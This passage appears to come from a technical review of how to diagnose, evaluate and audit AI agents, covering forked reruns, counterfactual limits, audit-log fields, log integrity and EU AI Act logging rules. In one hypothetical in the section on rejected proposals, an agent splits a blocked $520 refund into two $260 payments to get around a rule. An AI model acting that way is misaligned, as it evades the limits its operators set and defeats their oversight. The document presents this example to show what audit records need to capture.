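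Across the 47 runs, the judges blamed a step 162 times. In 107 of these cases (66%), the measured success rate did not fall at the blamed step, and for a second agent the figure was 63%. Only seven of the 162 labels matched the step with the largest fall.

The labels are a poor guide to where the agent lost its chance of success, but these results do not show that two thirds of them were wrong. The judges had to find the earliest error, and an agent may make a real error that it usually corrects later. In 43 cases, the agent's chance of success had fallen close to zero before the blamed step, so that step could hardly lower it further. And with 16 restarts on each side of a step, a true fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would go undetected roughly a third of the time.

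In 30 of the 47 runs, the success rate declined over several steps rather than at a single step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it identified the step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. They could be more confident that a run was unlikely to recover. If 24 restarts from a saved state all fail, the agent's chance of success from that state is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

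The measured curves were more useful for deciding when to start over. One rule was to restart a task from the beginning when a fresh start, with the steps that remained, was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. On the affected tasks, this raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting where a judge flagged a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because some judges also flagged mistakes in most successful runs. When Shen and colleagues then made 240 real restarts at the measured points, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing.

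Nobody would run hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart one task. The curves are more useful for testing cheaper warning signs.

The results also depend on how many steps the agent has left. Each restart received only the unused part of the original 100-step limit, and 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave each restart the full 100 steps on ten runs, the largest fall moved by more than three steps in four of them.

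### Staying within the combinations that were run

The agent workflow in *Learning What to Skip* has several optional parts. Its developers can run each task in full, then once without the verifier and once without the summarizer. The last two runs supply outcomes missing from logs of full runs, but they don't show what would happen with both parts removed. Removing the summarizer might be harmless when the verifier has checked the code but harmful when nothing has checked it.

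The paper's solution is a policy that never skips both the verifier and the summarizer. Once the two solution-writing agents have finished, the policy skips the verifier if a trained model predicts that this is safe and both programs pass the available tests. Otherwise it runs the verifier and may skip the summarizer. Each task therefore follows the full workflow, the workflow without the verifier, or the workflow without the summarizer. According to Proposition 2, the policy never relies on an untested combination, so every task's score in the test comes from an actual run.

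On one set of 100 programming tasks, the full workflow solved 63 and the workflow without the verifier solved 61. The policy skipped the verifier on 57 tasks and the summarizer on the other 43, and it solved the same 63 tasks as the full workflow. With no losses in 100 tasks, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

This restriction greatly reduces the number of runs needed. A workflow with ten optional parts has 1,024 possible combinations, but one full run and ten single-skip runs per task are enough to evaluate any policy that skips at most one part. These runs don't show whether skipping two parts would be better. The proposition also covers only tasks with recorded runs of each version. On a new task, the policy depends on its model's prediction that a skip is safe.

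### When replay can rule something out

Most of these results are statistical, but mathematical proof allows a stricter conclusion. Lean is a program that checks proofs by accepting or rejecting each step, called a tactic. A language model can propose tactics while a search program tries them in different orders. When the search fails, it may have missed a combination that works, or the model may never have proposed the right tactic.

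In *Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches with Exact Replay*, Farell and Bajaj tell these apart by saving every tactic the model proposed at each state the search reached. They then replay only those tactics, within fixed limits on time and proof length. The replay either finds a proof, runs out of time, or produces a "closed certificate", which shows that no path through the saved tactics proves the goal within those limits.

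Of 100 gaps cut from existing proofs, replay filled 10 and produced closed certificates for 74. Searching the same tactics again within the same limits would be pointless for those 74, so any repair has to add new tactics. Giving the model the statements of relevant lemmas led to 16 proofs among the 74, while a comparable effort spent on a wider search led to 6. Repeating these additions raised the total solved from 10 to 39.

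The certificate doesn't cover tactics the model never proposed. Many of the 74 goals could be proved once the model had more to work with, so an auditor who took a closed certificate as proof that a goal could not be proved would have been wrong about those.

Few other agents allow such a certificate. It is possible here because Lean definitively accepts or rejects each step and the saved list is short enough to search completely. If a coding agent's tests sometimes fail at random, trying every saved command once would not rule any of them out.

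### The average and the single occasion

Forked runs measure the average effect of an action. Even with plenty of data, the average may not show what would have happened on one particular occasion.

Suppose the agent approved a small claim and paid the wrong amount. The company forks that claim many times and finds that approval leads to the right refund in 50% of runs and human review in 80%. The average effect of human review is therefore +0.3. To ask whether it would have prevented this particular error, imagine 100 occasions on which we could somehow see the result of both actions under the same circumstances. The averages fit either of these possibilities:

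| | Both right | Only approval right | Only human review right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Second possibility | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

In both rows, approval is right 50 times and human review 80 times, so the forked runs would look the same. But human review would have fixed 30 of approval's 50 errors in the first row and all 50 in the second, so the chance that it would have prevented this error is between 60% and 100%. More forked runs can't narrow that range, because each run shows the result of only one action.

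If both actions were right half the time, the average effect would be zero, but the choice of action could have decided the outcome anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

The same caution applies to the Matplotlib run. The agent's success rate fell from 9 in 32 to zero at step 6, so the agent probably lost the task at that step. But 23 of the 32 restarts from before step 6 also failed, so we can't say that this run would have succeeded if the agent had chosen differently there.

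To find out what the other action would have done on a single occasion, we need the same chance events to happen in both runs. This is straightforward for events that don't depend on the agent. If the bank's server was down from 2:00 to 2:05, the test system can be down for the same five minutes in both runs. If nothing else is random, running each action once is then enough.

The agent's own random choices are harder to share between runs. After a different action, the model reads different text, so a random number that picked one word before now picks from another set of words. Reusing the seed would give a definite result, but another equally valid way of turning random numbers into words could give a different one. Choosing between these results requires a causal model, here meaning an assumption about how each chance event would have turned out after the other action. Forked runs can't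 test that assumption, since both rows of the table fit them equally well.

Meng and colleagues share random draws only to measure the average difference more precisely. If the draws line up as in the first row of the table, the difference between the two outcomes has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for independent runs. If they line up as in the second row, the variance is 0.61. The average difference is 0.3 in all three cases.

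### Where nobody can fork the run

All of these experiments ran in software that the researchers could copy. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to environments where restoring a state is reliable and doesn't take too many resources, and many agents operate in environments that don't meet those conditions.

A customer who has read the agent's reply can't go back to not having read it. The company can test the other reply on a simulated customer, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches real people. For future customers, it can choose between two replies at random and compare the average outcomes, but it will never see how any one customer would have responded to the reply they didn't get.

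A test system can show what refund the agent would have calculated, which was enough for the large claims, but not whether a customer would have returned an overpayment. If the agent actually sent the money or deleted the only copy of a file, there may be no earlier state to restore.

External services can change after the original run. If the agent checked an exchange rate or searched the web, a new run from the saved state gets current results, which may differ from the original ones. Using recorded responses avoids this only until the new run makes a request that the original run didn't.

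Liu and colleagues, Zhang, and Shen and colleagues all used openly available models, which anyone with a copy can run again. Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, only another model can finish the run, and the result shows how the replacement behaves from that point on.

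## What must be recorded so that decisions can be audited later?

Developers choose what an agent logs before anyone knows what an auditor will ask. They can repair some omissions later. If the refund company forgot to log the amount of each claim, it can probably find the amounts in its claims database. But it can't look up a proposal that a rule blocked, the probability with which the agent chose an action, or the state of the payment system at 14:02 on a past date unless software saved that information at the time.

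### One refund decision in full

Suppose the company approves a random 10% of large claims to learn how its agent handles them. This invented record describes one of those approvals.

| What an auditor may ask | Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Decision | Claim 4417, step 3, 3 March, 14:02:11 |
| | What the agent saw | Link to the full messages and tool results, with their hash |
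| | Action and arguments | Approve: pay $312.40 to the customer's card |
| | Result | Payment service accepted, reference 90211 |
| | Outcome | 3 March: not yet known. 9 April: 0, because the correct refund was $292.40 (grader version 3) |
| Can it be reproduced? | Model | Exact version, prompt version 12, temperature 1 as sent |
| | Tools | Refund calculator 2.8, payment service 5.1 |
| | State | Snapshot 4417-3, random seed 42, stream position 31 |
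| Would another rule have decided differently? | Rule in force | Version 7: claims over the limit go to a human, except in the random test |
| | Values compared | Amount $312.40, limit $200.00 |
| | Available actions | Approve, send to a human (complete list) |
| | Agent's own proposal | Approve |
| | Rejected action | Send to a human (no outcome) |
| How would another policy have done? | Propensities | Approve 0.10, send to a human 0.90 |
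| | Random draw | 0.037, so approve |
| | Test allowance | $640 of the day's $2,000 already used |
| Can the record be trusted? | Protection | Hash of the previous record, digital signature |

### What happened?

An auditor needs each action's arguments and results as well as its name. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for whether actions are logged and how completely they are logged. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the log holds for the actions that do appear.

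Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a refund: the claim number, the amount paid, the payment method, the payment service's reply and the person or rule that authorized it. If the log holds only the claim number for each of the 720 approvals, its action coverage is 1 and its record fidelity is 0.2. If it holds all five fields for half of the approvals and nothing for the rest, coverage is 0.5 and fidelity is 1.

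Both measures count only steps that the agent took. A refund log with every field filled in would score 1 on each, but its branch coverage for a policy that approves everything would still be 0.8.

Nian and colleagues define the two measures but don't report either one for a real system. As indirect evidence, they offer an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the 617, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a tool that accepts dangerous input can still log it accurately.

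There is better evidence that the arguments in tool calls matter. Khatchadourian ran two models three times each on invented financial cases and compared the 570 runs that had complete records. On average, about 95% of the runs matched the most common decision for their case. For the sequence of tool names, the match rates were 69% for one model and 67% for the other. They fell to 52% and 45% when the comparison included the arguments.

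In one case, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision. But one run searched the history of fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found an entry describing 50 earlier cases. A log of only the tool names would not show that the runs had relied on different evidence.

Logging software can also destroy results after saving them. In the earlier experiments on whether financial agents repeat themselves, the software rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs and replaced the tool outputs with empty lists. Khatchadourian therefore could not use those logs to check whether the evidence supported what the agents had said, though these were probably the cases most worth checking. The tools were simulated, so calling them again with the same arguments might have recovered the outputs,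 but the logs did not always keep the arguments.

In the same logs, the software also recorded a default decision whenever it found no valid one in a model's answer. In the data-repair task, the default was "quarantine". All three runs of the negative-price case described earlier have that decision, and we can't tell from the log whether the model chose it or the software filled it in. A record needs different values for a tool that returned nothing, a result nobody saved and a default the software supplied.

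Comparing repeated runs doesn't reveal calls that are missing from all of them. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from each. The damaged records still agreed perfectly, and all of them passed a format check. A check for required tools found the loss in only 24, because the other 24 runs had not needed any tools. The program that ran the tools had also written a second record as each call finished, and comparison with that record caught all 48. Both recorders ran in the same process, so a fault affecting both could have gone unnoticed. The refund company could use a more independent second record, such as the bank's list of payments.

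Some information can survive without a log, but only if developers have prepared for it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's word choices, so that an auditor with the right key can identify which agent wrote which passage. In their tests, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, a stricter measure of agent-level attribution fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Such a signal could not recover a missing argument or a refused proposal.

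### Can it be reproduced?

For an exact replay, the record must include the conditions described earlier, from the model version to the position in the random stream. The software should log the settings it sent to the model, which may differ from those in a configuration file. Khatchadourian found that the logs for Anthropic's models listed a temperature of 0, although the requests had not specified one, so the models had run at the provider's default. Replaying those runs at 0 would have tested a different policy.

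*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a metric for how much of a decision someone could reconstruct from a record. The released software checks for twelve kinds of evidence, such as the exact model version, the raw messages and tool calls, and the identity of whatever scored the run. Each counts 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the score is the average.

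| Record | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, using a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Hand-built example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Invented billing conversation, basic log | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.542 |
| Same conversation, with more fields | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |

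The last two rows describe the same conversation and successful result, but the fuller row adds the exact model version and names the run's scorer and monitor. A release check that requires a named scorer or monitor blocks the basic row and passes the fuller one.

The single score can be misleading. The two public logs have the same score but different gaps. One does not record what scored the run, and the other has an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. Two of the twelve checks give credit for information supplied by the person or software doing the scoring. Without those two checks, both logs would score 0.35.

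An average can also be high when one kind of evidence is missing, if other kinds are plentiful. A record with eleven of the twelve fields scores 0.92 even if the missing field is the only one the auditor needs. Solozobov's full design avoids this by using the lowest score among the properties a claim depends on, but the released software doesn't do this yet.

Solozobov also asks whether a record would allow someone to restart the decision with one thing changed, and lists six preconditions:

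- the exact model version;
- the full input, including tool definitions and any memory;
- the seed and sampling settings, or known limits on the randomness;
- what any monitor was able to see;
- the permissions and policy in force;
- a way to re-create the environment and the tools' side effects.

None of the six records in the table met the preconditions. None could have passed in full, because the software never gives more than partial credit for notes on counterfactual replay. It also tests only part of the list. The specific gaps are more informative than the overall result. None of the three records from real software identified the exact model version or had a complete link back to a run that someone could replay.

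### Would another rule have decided differently?

To reassess a decision, an auditor needs the rule in force, the values it compared and the actions that were available, as in Reckon's classes. The example record contains the amount of claim 4417 and the agent's proposal to approve it, so an auditor can tell that a limit of $350 would have let the claim through without the random test.

Leaving out one field can make a whole kind of rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on some field, and no relevant entry in the log contains it, the log can't show whether the agent complied. For example, a company may require a manager's approval before any refund over $500. If the software never logs approvals, the log can't show whether any refund over $500 broke the rule, however many refunds it contains. An auditing program should then return "undecidable", because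 treating a missing approval record as either a violation or compliance would be a guess.

The record should include refused proposals and retries for the same reason. Suppose the agent proposes a $520 refund, a rule blocks it, and the agent then pays the customer $260 twice. An auditor who sees only completed payments will find two ordinary refunds and miss that the agent may have split the payment to get around the rule. The record should also include the reason for each refusal. In the banking experiment described earlier, Khatchadourian could separate refusals by a guardrail from refusals caused by a size limit only because the software had logged them differently.

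Nian and colleagues note that a gap in the log may mean that a stage of the run never happened or that nobody recorded it. They suggest logging when each stage begins and ends. An auditor can then see from the log that a review began and ended without an approval, instead of having to infer it from a gap.

A list of rejected actions still does not show what would have happened if the agent had taken them. The example record shows that the company could have sent claim 4417 to a human, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed the $20 overpayment. The list does provide alternatives to test later, from a saved state or on similar claims.

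### How would another policy have done?

Reweighting a log requires the propensity of each action. Token probabilities don't directly provide this, because many texts can lead to the same action. For example, the agent might write "The receipt matches, so I'll approve this" or "Approved, since the item came back undamaged", and make the same payment either way.

Suppose the agent approves a certain kind of claim 90% of the time, and the text in the log had a probability of 0.002. The correct weight for a policy that always approves is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Using the probability of the text instead would give 1 / 0.002, or 500. Far too many texts end in approval to find the probability of approval by adding up theirs.

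The surrounding program can also change the propensity. Suppose a model chooses approval 80% of the time and human review 10% of the time, and produces an unreadable answer the other 10%. If the program retries until it gets a readable answer, the propensity to approve rises to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

One remedy is to give the model the same input many times and count its actions. If 90 of 100 repeats end in approval, the estimated probability of approval is 0.90, give or take 0.06. This works poorly for rare actions, which may never appear in the repeats. The company also has to do it while the same model is still available.

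Letting ordinary code make some of the choices is more reliable. In the example record, the test software drew a number between 0 and 1 and approved the claim because the number was below 0.10. The propensities are therefore exactly 0.10 for approving and 0.90 for not approving, whatever the model's own probabilities are.

If code makes only some of the choices, the record must show which ones. Suppose the agent decides on small claims, except for a random 10% that software sends to approval or human review with equal probability. If the agent's own propensity to approve a claim is m, the overall propensity is 0.9m + 0.05, which can't be calculated if m is unknown. But if the record identifies the decisions made by software, an analyst can use those alone, because each action had a known propensity of 0.5.

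### What a few random approvals are worth

Approving 10% of the 200 large claims gives about 20 outcomes. If the agent gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error for large claims is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. That is a wide margin, but large claims are only a fifth of all requests, so they add only 0.2 × 0.22, or about 4 points, to the margin for the policy's overall score. Without any outcomes for approved large claims, the worst-case interval was 10 points either side of its middle.

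The next table assumes that the agent gets half of large claims right and human reviewers get 90% right, so each random approval causes 0.4 extra errors on average.

| Large claims approved at random | Outcomes | Margin for large claims | Contribution to overall margin | Extra wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 22 points | 4.4 points | 8 |
| 25% | 50 | 14 points | 2.8 points | 20 |
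| 50% | 100 | 10 points | 2.0 points | 40 |

The first 20 approvals are the most informative. If 10 of them went right, the estimate for approving everything would be 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. That is clearly worse than the current policy's 0.904, even allowing for the uncertainty about small claims. The company could then abandon the change after about eight extra mistakes. If 18 went right, the estimate would be 0.90, and the company would need a much larger test to tell the two policies apart.

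### Safe limits on randomizing

The agent could calculate refunds for all 200 large claims without paying them, much as in the forked runs on old claims. This would supply ten times as many outcomes as random approvals. Random approvals are more useful when the outcome depends on what customers do afterwards, such as disputing the payment.

Some actions are too harmful to try at random, so the log will have no support for them. Suppose the company excludes the 80 claims for about $1,000 from its test. It would get about 12 outcomes from the 120 claims for about $300, but the excluded claims are 8% of all requests, so its worst-case interval would still be at least 8 points wide.

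A spending limit also changes the propensities. Suppose the test allowance runs out after half of the large claims have arrived. The propensity of approval is then 0 for the rest, even if the configuration file still lists 0.10. There would be about 10 approvals, and with a weight of 10 each they would represent only 100 of the 200 claims. The log has to record the propensity that applied to each decision, which is why the example record includes the allowance.

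Randomizing also means treating customers with identical claims differently. That may be acceptable when the difference is who calculates a refund, provided the company corrects any mistakes. It would be much harder to defend in decisions about loans, job applications or medical treatment.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The company may not learn for weeks that a refund was wrong. Suppose the agent approves 100 large claims and pays the wrong amount on 20 of them, but customers have reported only eight errors after a week. If the company counts every claim without a complaint as correct, the agent's success rate seems to be 92% when it is actually 80%. The comparison with human review is also biased if errors are found faster under one action than the other.

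A record therefore needs a value for "not yet known", and the software should add each later result as a new entry with its own date. Claim 4417 has two entries, so an auditor can see what the company knew on 3 March and what it learned by 9 April. The company should also compare the results of actions after the same waiting time. Customers who were overpaid may never complain, so the company could check a random sample of refunds itself.

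### Integrity, privacy and storage

An auditor has to know that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, the system accepts only new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. At the third, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. At the highest, the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them. Signing an old log protects it only from then on, since somebody may have edited it earlier.

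This protection need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model usually takes at least a second. The gate stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, so adding it can change the agent's behavior as well as record it. Nian and colleagues developed the tools behind all of these results, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of one working system.

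Detailed records can conflict with privacy law, which generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redacting records, restricting access and storing hashes in place of sensitive text, but they don't establish which of these would leave enough for an audit. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a value they already have, but not to explain a value that nobody kept. Hashing may also fail to hide sensitive values. A computer can hash all 100,000 possible amounts up to $1,000, to the cent, almost instantly and find the one that matches, unless the hash includes a secret key.

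The refund company could keep claim amounts, actions, propensities and outcomes for years, and delete the customers' messages after a few months. It could then still test a new refund limit on old decisions, but not a rule that depends on what the customers wrote.

Text takes fairly little space to store. In Khatchadourian's banking experiment, 28% of the proposals meant for the general-model guardrail came with more than 90,000 bytes. At 100,000 bytes per decision, a million decisions would take up 100 gigabytes. A one-gigabyte snapshot for each decision would take 10,000 times as much, so most companies would have to save only the changes between snapshots, or keep snapshots for a sample of runs.

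That sample should also be drawn with known probabilities. Suppose the refund company keeps full records of all 96 failures in its log and a random 5% of the 904 successes, or about 45. Failures then make up 68% of the kept records, although they were fewer than 10% of the requests. If the company has recorded the 5% sampling rate, an analyst can correct for this by giving each sampled success a weight of 20.

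### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists high-risk fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not a shop's refund agent.

Three articles cover the logs:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* specifies events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor its operation.
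- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum period for deployers, the organizations that use the system, and for the logs under their control.

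Article 12 does not list rejected actions, propensities or saved states. It gives a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric systems, which identify people by comparing them with a database. These systems' logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log with only these fields would omit the input for searches that found no match, so an auditor could not use it to look for people the system missed.

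Six months may also be too short for some audits. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, and that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For a refund sent to a human for review, a fuller record would show what the reviewer saw and whether they changed the agent's figure. This is an interpretation of the law, as Article 12 does not list these details.

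These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But it lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for regulated products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

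### OpenTelemetry

A company that wants to record more than the law requires can start from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Solozobov cites its conventions for AI agents as a precedent for putting different vendors' records into one format. The 2025 version of these conventions had standard fields for the model, its sampling settings and the available tools, with optional fields for each tool call's arguments and results. It had no standard field for a rejected action or a propensity. Developers can add their own fields for both, but another company's software can't interpret them unless the two companies agree on a definition.
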